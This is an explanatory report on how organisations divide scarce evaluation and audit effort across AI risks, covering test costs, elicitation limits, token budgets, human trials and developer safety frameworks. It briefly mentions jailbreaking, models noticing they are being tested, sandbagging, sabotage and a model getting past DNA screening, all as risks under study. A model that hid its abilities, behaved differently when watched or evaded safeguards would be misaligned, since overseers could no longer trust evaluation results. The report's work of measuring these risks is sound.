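# How organisations allocate limited evaluation and audit effort across AI risks

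## What is being allocated, and who decides

Before an AI company releases a new model, it tests the model for dangers, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These structured tests are called evaluations. Developers (the companies that build the models), government institutes and independent organisations all run them, but none can run every evaluation that might reveal a danger. Allocating evaluation effort means choosing which dangers to test for and how thoroughly to test for each.

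Suppose a developer has a finished model, one evaluation team and two weeks until release. The team knows how to test whether the model can help with biological weapons, is skilled at hacking, tends to deceive users or has filters that can be bypassed. Any one of these tests could take the full two weeks, so the team has to decide what to leave out before it knows what any of them would have found.

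The nonprofit SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and got four days. Under AEF-1, a standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

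### The kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how it usually behaves. For instance, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses, many of them about why an experiment has gone wrong. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent, and SecureBio reported that every human expert who took the test scored lower.

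A model's behaviour is distinct from its capabilities. A model may be able to deceive its users but hardly ever do so, or it may have middling abilities but often exceed its instructions. To test Astra's behaviour, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often the model was flagged for serious misaligned conduct, meaning conduct that goes against what people intended. Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that a model may notice it is being tested in any of its alignment tests.

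Tests of safeguards check whether a model's protections hold. These include the refusals that a developer trains into the model and the filters placed around it. SecureBio's BioTIER test mixes biological prompts that a model should refuse with harmless ones that it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 percent of the safe ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*; the best models refuse over 90 percent of the high-risk prompts. Safeguards are also the usual target of red teaming, in which people or programs make open-ended attempts to get a model to fail. For Astra, OpenAI replayed the jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's protections) found in earlier testing, then used automated attackers to look for new ones.

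The last group of risks is effects on society. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of early warning about which jobs AI is likely to automate. Speakers at a 2024 workshop, summarised in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), were also concerned with biased decisions. These effects depend on who uses a system and for what, so an evaluation schedule that ends on release day leaves little room to study them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) holds that understanding a system's risk in practice requires looking at real deployments.

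One session with a model seldom serves two of these purposes. SecureBio needed OpenAI to switch off the biological content filters to measure GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology, but this meant it could draw no clear conclusion about how accurately the released product would refuse requests. A team that wants both answers has to run separate tests with the filters off and on.

An audit is broader than an evaluation. It is an outside examination of a developer's claims, tests and safety practices, and may include the model itself. For example, an auditor may examine whether the evaluation team had enough time, which no test of the model can show. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want outsiders placed inside the companies to examine training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices, incidents of real-world harm, and the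 systems themselves. The terms are not yet settled. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "assurance" for a review of both how an organisation builds a system and what the system does, which overlaps heavily with what others call an audit.

### Four scarce resources

SecureBio ran short of calendar time on Astra. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Money does little to help, because nobody can test a version of the model that does not exist yet, and some faults are slow to appear however many people are looking. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) counts faults in swarms of agents, long tasks and models with memory among these slow faults, and proposes a legal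 minimum wait that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

Computing power used for safety work cannot also be used to research better models or serve paying customers. Published data on the split are poor. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, with the warning that the number is based on best-effort labels for a single week. The estimate also covers all safety work, not just evaluation.

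Expert labour is scarce because evaluators must understand both the dangerous subject and the AI system. For the open-ended part of its GPT-5.5 assessment, SecureBio used three PhD scientists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them. They spent about 22 hours in total talking with the test models, roughly one working day each. The need for independence narrows the pool further. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies they assess.

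The fourth resource is access to the model. SecureBio asks developers for a version close to the one that customers will get, and also for one without filters or safety training, to see what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. One of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol concerned the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. The version that OpenAI meant to launch refused the task, while a "railfree" version, with the learned refusals removed, achieved the highest score that SecureBio had recorded on that test. An evaluator with access only to the first version would have learned that the model refuses the task, but not how well it could do it.

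This list leaves out money because the four items on it differ so much in how quickly money can buy them. Computing power is easy to buy, but hiring experts takes time. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it still depends on developers for access to their unreleased models.

### Who allocates, and for which decisions

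Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers do much of the testing themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, an internal team usually assesses what the model can do first, then assesses the mitigations against misuse and failure. Outside testers may complement either stage.

Developers also set the terms for those outsiders, choosing the dates, the model versions and whether the filters stay on. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

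Government institutes bring public money and, in some fields, knowledge that companies lack. Under a voluntary arrangement, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that chained ordinary software flaws to weaknesses in the AI and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The institutes also write shared methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten member governments and blocs include Kenya and the European Union. The British institute, UK AISI (2026), presents that guidance as support for third-party evaluators.

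Independent evaluators such as SecureBio and METR choose their own methods, but they disclose limits to their independence. METR is funded by donations but receives model access and free usage from the companies it assesses, and it has acknowledged that this encourages a cordial relationship, NPR reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states more bluntly that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies produce or assessors that companies select. This slightly overstates the case, since no company selected CAISI as a vendor, although CAISI also gained access only with companies' consent.

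Allocation usually happens in two steps. A developer sets the days, versions and topics available for testing, and an evaluator then decides how to divide its effort within those limits. Anyone judging a test plan has to examine both steps, because an evaluator can divide four days sensibly even if four days was the wrong amount of time.

The results feed several decisions, some of which need an answer earlier than others. The decision the public sees is whether to release a model. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI has said it will act when a model reaches the "critical" threshold, which means the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems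 without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The assessments also informed a decision about safeguards, and on 1 September OpenAI set out its preparations for a safe release.

A developer's own staff may use a model long before any customer sees it, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that a powerful misaligned model could lead to loss of control at this stage, or even during training. The decision to continue training comes earlier still. annawang considers a rule that would delay training of the next version until tests on the last one finish, and rejects it, partly because developers would respond by submitting fewer versions for testing.

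A test cannot change a decision made before it finishes. SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol only after the limited release, so the 66 percent result could affect the decision on wider access but not the decision to give the first customers access. This is one reason why draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, asks evaluators to write down at the start what they want to measure and how someone will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

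### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, we know it can do that task. When it fails, either the model lacks the ability or the testers did not draw it out. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that no principled method exists for telling when it is complete. In their example from 2024, the first test understated a model's ability by a factor of twenty. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of memory flaws in software on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

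A little probability shows how the asymmetry works. Let *p* be the evaluator's prior probability that the model has the ability, and *s* the chance that the test would reveal the ability if it were there. Suppose also that a model without the ability never passes. After a pass, the probability is 1. After a failure it is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

In an invented example, an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some ability (*p* = 0.5). If the test would reveal the ability 90 percent of the time when it is present (*s* = 0.9), a failure to find it lowers that probability to about 9 percent. If *s* is only 0.3, the probability falls to 41 percent, and the evaluator has learned very little. But nobody knows *s*, and the first testers of GPT-4 Turbo could not tell from their own result how much they were missing.

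Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds. For planning tests this is somewhat too strong, for a reason they give themselves. When the worry is misuse by people, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers will. A skilled team with plenty of time and a model without guardrails can probably outdo amateurs, so if the team fails to find a danger, that is some evidence that amateurs won't find it either, but much weaker evidence that a state won't. When the worry is a model that acts on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and the model may use abilities that no tester discovered.

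Behavioural tests are lopsided in the same way. They can show that a model misbehaves, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Some researchers still give weight to tests that find no misbehaviour. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. That evidence will be weaker if models get better at recognising tests, which the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam says is happening.

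A model's success on a test shows that it can do the task, but evaluators must still judge whether that ability could lead to real-world harm. The railfree GPT-5.6 Sol found a way past a DNA screening system, but SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out.

This affects how effort is allocated, because one afternoon may be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but a team needs a lot of time, computing power, experts and access to have good grounds for thinking it is not. A team that is short of these will tend to find nothing.

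### Not run, run badly, not reported

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. If it contains no good evidence about some danger, any of three things may have happened.

The first is that nobody ran the test. SecureBio disclosed that it had not systematically assessed how well GPT-5.5's safeguards resisted jailbreaking, so it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get round them. Dangers that nobody has thought of also go untested, and no one can disclose those.

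In other cases someone ran a test, but the results were not good enough to rely on. In the same assessment, SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 nine protein-design tasks, and the model refused most of them so often that the few remaining runs supported no firm conclusion. The testers could see that refusals were the problem, but bad test design is harder to spot. Anthropic researchers, whose November 2026 paper Kumari summarises, warn that a model which refuses every question about suicide will score well on a test of refusal rates without being any safer for a person in distress. They also warn that a model may refuse a request once and grant it several questions later, which a single-question test will miss. Scores also mean little if the test questions were in the training data.

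In the remaining case, the test took place and may have been a good one, but its result was never published. No common standard governs what goes into these reports, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now". There can be a good reason to withhold results, since some biology findings would help people who want to cause harm. SecureBio withholds such material and states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It does not let developers remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

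These problems need different remedies. A missing test calls for more resources or different priorities. A bad test may call for running fewer tests and putting more effort into each. An unreported result needs disclosure, to the public or to someone with clearance to read it, and hardly any further testing. But the three can look identical from outside, which limits what anyone can infer by counting. Counting the gaps in system cards will overstate how many tests developers skipped, because some of the gaps are unpublished results. Counting the reported tests will overstate how many dangers someone has properly examined, because some of those tests are bad.

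## What each test costs and what a cheaper version misses

Putting one question to a model costs about a cent, while a trial of whether models help beginners with laboratory biology cost $1.9 million. A team on a tight budget will tend to choose cheaper tests, so it needs to know what they miss.

### Question sets

Once someone has written a question set, a computer can run and mark it with hardly any staff. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 16 of 19 sets of short questions and exercises would cost less than two cents per question to run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At two cents each, the 322 questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test would cost under $7.

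Writing the questions is the expensive part. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Evaluators can reuse a set on every new model, which spreads the cost, but METR points out that most sets become too easy for models within months. After that, evaluators can no longer use a set as evidence that models know less than experts do.

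Question sets also test only what a model can put into a reply. Someone worried about hacking needs to know whether the model can work its way through a network for hours and recover from its own mistakes.

### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model works alone over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools, stores its notes and controls when the model can try again. Every step sends more text through the model. Song and colleagues also priced four agent benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that produce a score) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, at between $0.38 and $1.89 per task.

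The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents on the same tasks, publishes its costs. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an April article from the EvalEval Coalition, the leaderboard paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by 9 models at tasks from 9 benchmarks. That averages $1.84 per attempt, but costs vary widely. One agent's run through all 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, cost $2,829 before any discount for reused text. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median GAIA run at $140.

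The choice of model explains part of the spread in cost, and the scaffold explains much of the rest. The EvalEval article cites Exgentic's $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups, which found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40 percent of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42 percent. High spending is therefore poor evidence that a test measured a model's best performance.

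Most of these prices cover a single attempt at each task, but agents' results vary from one attempt to the next. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60 percent on one run to 25 percent when it has to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

Tests for dangerous abilities need repeats for a different reason, because an attacker may need only one success. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *q*, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

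1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose *q* is 5 percent. One attempt will miss the ability 95 times in 100, and eight attempts will still miss it about two times in three. A 90 percent chance of seeing it takes 45 attempts, which cost about $83 at the leaderboard's average price. That is cheap for one task but adds up quickly over a few hundred tasks and several models.

Tasks that require the agent to do AI research cost even more. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and costs about $9,500 per agent, mostly for running the model. Because many groups can't afford that, OpenAI made a version that costs about $4,200, where the agent writes the code but nobody runs it. This version can show that the code looks right, but not that it reproduces the paper's results.

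### Cutting a benchmark down

A team can also save money by running only part of a benchmark. The EvalEval article claims that evaluators can cut the computing for question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but can cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks.

The first figure comes from an analysis of HELM, a large suite of language tests from Stanford, and similar work supports it. One team shrank a set of 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2 percent. This works because large question sets are repetitive and models differ on a small share of the questions. Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks, so the same 140-fold cut would leave a 50-task benchmark with less than one. Each task is also a long run with a noisy result that depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

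The second figure comes from Ndzomga, who kept only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had solved. In a standard model of test scores, a task that an agent solves with probability *p* provides information about that agent's ability in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is one half and about 0.02 when *p* is 2 percent, so a task that almost no agent solves is of little use for ranking agents. The filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks. This reduced their number by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, slightly less than the EvalEval article gives.

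More recent work has gone beyond that range. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that 15 randomly chosen tasks per benchmark gave rankings that correlated at 0.93 with those from the full benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimated saving was 82 percent, a more than fivefold reduction. *EarlyEval* (2026) keeps all the tasks but stops each attempt early and predicts how it would have ended. Song and colleagues replaced agent tasks with about 100 cheap questions, chosen because their scores best predicted results on an agent benchmark. They estimated those results with an average error under 4 percent for less than 1 percent of the cost. The limit of 3.5 therefore applies to one way of choosing tasks, and other methods can make agent testing much cheaper.

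Most of these savings are less useful for safety testing than they look. Ndzomga's short benchmarks kept the ranking of agents but were much worse at predicting their actual scores, and he warns against using them for claims about absolute ability. Saying that a model has crossed a developer's threshold is such a claim, because the threshold concerns whether the model can do something dangerous, regardless of its rank. Ndzomga's filter also removes the hardest tasks, which are often the ones that would show a new danger.

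The method in *PACE* predicts task scores from cheaper questions, but it learned the link between the two from only 14 models. That link might not hold for a new model that is unusually good at long tasks, and the questions alone would not reveal the problem. They are reasonable for tracking a model during training, when a team wants frequent rough estimates, but a poor basis for declaring it safe to release.

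### How the computing budget changes the result

Language models read and write text in short chunks called tokens, and companies charge by the token. Agent tests usually stop an attempt once it has used a set number of them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that this limit can make models look much less capable than they are. On AISI's hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing work that takes a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing work that takes about 14 hours. These durations are rough because AISI gets them by fitting a curve to success rates. A simpler count supports the finding, since around 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when agents had at least 10 million tokens.

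Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours for The Last Ones, its simulated network attack. No model completed it with a limit under 30 million tokens. A low limit also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

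The technical paper behind these findings gives a more mixed picture. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task, and added earlier data from two sets of hacking tests. That made twelve models and seven benchmarks in all. They then compared scores at the budgets that published tests commonly use with scores at much larger ones:

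| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

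The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Spending more on every test would waste money. Testers already allow large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so there was little left to gain, and HealthBench scores hardly changed even though its usual budget is tiny.

Some of the gain also depends on help that a real user might not have. In half of the attempts, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, since an intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but a beginner growing cells in a laboratory may not find out for days that something has gone wrong.

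A team can check whether its own token limit is too low by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit. McFadyen and colleagues divide the difference by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 57 percent with 5 million tokens and 60 percent with 10 million, it is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the test has stopped too soon. They treat a gain under 1 point as weak growth. The check needs no extra runs, because the longer attempts already contain the shorter ones.

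Evaluators can use extra tokens for one long attempt or several fresh ones. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gains shrank, and beyond a certain length a new attempt added more than continuing an old one. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget across attempts helps least when the agent has to build on earlier work in a persistent environment, as in software engineering.

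Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost up to $1,775 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and up to $35,500 at 50 million, assuming an average price of $2 per million tokens.

An expensive test gives early warning of abilities that few criminals would pay for at such prices, but that many more people will soon be able to afford. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even at the slow end, an attack that costs $100 in tokens today would cost about $11 a year from now.

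### Experts and their materials

Expert red teaming can find problems that nobody thought to put into a benchmark. Its cost is harder to estimate, but at an assumed $200 an hour, SecureBio's 22 hours of open-ended work on GPT-5.5 would cost $4,400, which is small compared with the cost of a large agent test.

The materials that experts need can cost far more. In the summer of 2026, a client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that he would have to buy information about such flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of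 running the tests.

Published software flaws are practically free, but they may be in a model's training data, so a success might show only that the model memorised the answer. One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would avoid buying unpublished flaws, but the model would be probing software that other people depend on.

### A trial with people

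None of these tests shows whether a person could do more harm with a model than without one. To find that out for biology, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave all of them internet access. About half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone attempted tasks that represent the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

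The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. It needed a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous organisms, approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials, and models without their safety filters. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that safety officers watched over the participants throughout. The researchers paid participants by the hour, blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, and had scientists judge the samples without knowing which group had produced them. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says the trial took four people more than a year.

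Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The result surprised many experts, because models were already outscoring virologists on written questions. A team that relied only on such questions would probably have overestimated how much the models helped beginners.

The researchers had expected about 19 percent of participants to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial, despite its price, had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, raising that chance to 90 percent would take roughly 430 people per group, more than five times as many as took part.

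Hong and colleagues got more information from the same participants by recording how far each person progressed. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that the models helped somewhat. Measuring partial progress is much cheaper than recruiting hundreds more people, but completing a step is weaker evidence of danger than completing the whole process.

Trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR therefore proposes using the cheaper tests for each release and running trials about twice a year to check whether those tests can be trusted. METR concedes that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer that has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it) can't do this, because it can't take them back.

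METR argues that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money, and that adding another model to a trial is easy once participants have been recruited. It is easy to give participants another model to use, but comparing the models with each other would mean splitting the participants into smaller groups, and this trial already had too few people.

### What organisations spend in total

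Cottier estimated in May 2025 that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year", but he gives no figure for what any company or institute actually spends. Neither METR's account of the biology trial nor the EvalEval article, which covers individual tests in detail, gives one either. Without a disclosed total, an outsider can estimate the cost of a test that a developer skipped, but not what share of the developer's evaluation budget it would have taken.

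### Finding the resource that runs out first

A price list is not enough to plan with, because a team can run out of something else before it runs out of money. Take an invented team that is testing a model on hacking tasks. Each attempt uses 20 million tokens at $2 per million, runs for a day, and takes an expert 15 minutes to check afterwards. The team has the following resources:

| Resource | Amount available | Needed per attempt | Attempts possible |
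|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 60 hours | 15 minutes | 240 |
| Calendar time | 8 days, with 40 attempts running at once | 1 day | 320 |
| Access to the model | 8 billion tokens | 20 million tokens | 400 |
| Computing budget | $18,000 | $40 | 450 |

The team can complete 240 attempts, because after that nobody has time to check the results. It will have spent $9,600 on computing, and a larger computing budget would not allow more attempts. If it finds a second expert with another 60 hours, calendar time becomes the limit, at 320 attempts. Four more days would raise that limit to 480, but the developer's token allowance would stop the team at 400. If the developer then raised the allowance to 12 billion tokens, the computing budget would become the limit, at 450.

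The same calculation shows when a cheaper test is not worth the saving. With only one expert, the team could halve the token limit and save $4,800, but it would still complete only 240 attempts, and each would be more likely to miss an ability that takes a long time to show. The team would do better to raise the limit. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the tokens it uses, the team could set the limit at about 26 million tokens and still complete all 240 attempts within its eight days, token allowance and computing budget.

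## Deciding which risks must be tested, how deeply and when

The team in that example had already chosen hacking as the risk to test. Large developers decide much of this in advance, in published policies that list the dangers their staff must test for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. These policies commonly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a danger becomes severe and the developer has to add protections.

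### Which risks are on the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the dangers that OpenAI measures whenever it releases a major model. The model's ability must be measurable and must plausibly lead to the harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

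Three dangers meet all five conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High when it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It reaches Critical when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the laboratory work itself through connected equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

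OpenAI puts five more dangers on a research list, promising to study them and develop tests but not committing to measure them for each release. They are acting alone over long periods, deliberately doing badly in tests (sandbagging), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. The measurement condition can keep a serious danger off the main list, as happened with nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved them to the research list partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Its other reasons, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, are about the danger itself.

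A danger on the main list may not get its own tests. OpenAI prioritises biological evaluations and also uses them as indicators of chemical weapons risk. This avoids a separate set of tests, but could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It argued that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected more generally that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks. OpenAI (2026) later published a separate framework to explain how it meets European and Californian law. This framework covers harmful manipulation, so the company now has to assess a risk that it had removed from the Preparedness Framework.

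Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026, with four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for a model to commit high-stakes sabotage, and the automation of research in important fields such as AI. The policy, now at version 3.4, is built around a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, in which the company sets out its case about the risks. The research organisation GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers the roadmap and the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. Anthropic says that, since version 3.2, the trust that helps choose its board can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report.

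Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. By version 3.0, in September 2025, these covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Version 3.1 merged AI research with misalignment. It also added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an updated post. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

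| Danger | OpenAI (version 2) | Anthropic (version 3.0) | Google DeepMind (versions 3.0 and 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No separate threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No separate threshold | Threshold |
| Faster AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
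| Models working against their developers | Research only | Threshold for sabotage | Threshold, merged with AI research |
| Manipulation | Excluded | No separate threshold | Threshold |

A developer may well test for a danger that has no threshold, but no result would require it to act, which makes the test easier to drop when time is short. The table does not include biased decisions or job losses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes these policies as covering large-scale risks to public safety and national security, so evaluations of smaller or slower harms have to compete for resources outside these policies.

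A threshold is also of limited use if nobody has decided what to do when a model crosses it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported later that month, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

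### Cheap tests that trigger expensive ones

No developer can run an eight-week laboratory trial for every model and every danger on its list. Developers usually start with a screening test, which takes little effort, and use the result to decide whether to run a more demanding one.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide that the model has reached that level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming, a laboratory study or an outside assessment. If the scores stay below their thresholds, the committee may recommend no further action. The automated tests therefore also affect whether outside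 evaluators see the model, because OpenAI brings them in when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing.

In *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024), Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed running public question sets often during development and sending the models with high scores to experts for private testing. Public question sets are cheap, but their writers have to leave out sensitive details about weapons. Experts working in private can include those details, but their tests cost much more.

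They made this conditional on someone first running both kinds of test on a range of models and checking that the scores rise together. The biology trial described in the previous section is a partial and discouraging check, since models with high written scores hardly changed how many beginners completed the core tasks. This is a smaller problem for a screen, because overstating danger wastes money on deep tests but doesn't let a dangerous model through, as understating it would.

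Developers and regulators have since adopted the same order. OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives date from April 2025, and the European Union's code of practice, published that July, allows lighter tests at set points during development before a full assessment. METR proposes running cheap tests on each release and more expensive human trials about twice a year, so that the trials take place even if the cheap tests find no cause for concern.

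A screen can miss dangerous models. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have some dangerous ability. A screen costs $500 per model, flags 80 percent of the dangerous models, and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others.

| | Models with the ability | Models without it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen flags | 8 | 18 |
| Screen clears | 2 | 72 |

The 26 flagged models then get a deep test that costs $20,000 per model and finds the ability 90 percent of the time when it is there. We assume that the test never raises a false alarm. On average, it identifies 7.2 of the 8 dangerous models among them. The whole process misses 2.8 of the original 10 and costs $570,000. Giving all 100 models the deep test would have found 9 and cost $2 million.

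In general, if the screen flags a dangerous model with probability *s*, and the deep test then finds the ability in a flagged model with probability *d*, the chance that the whole process finds it is

*s* × *d*.

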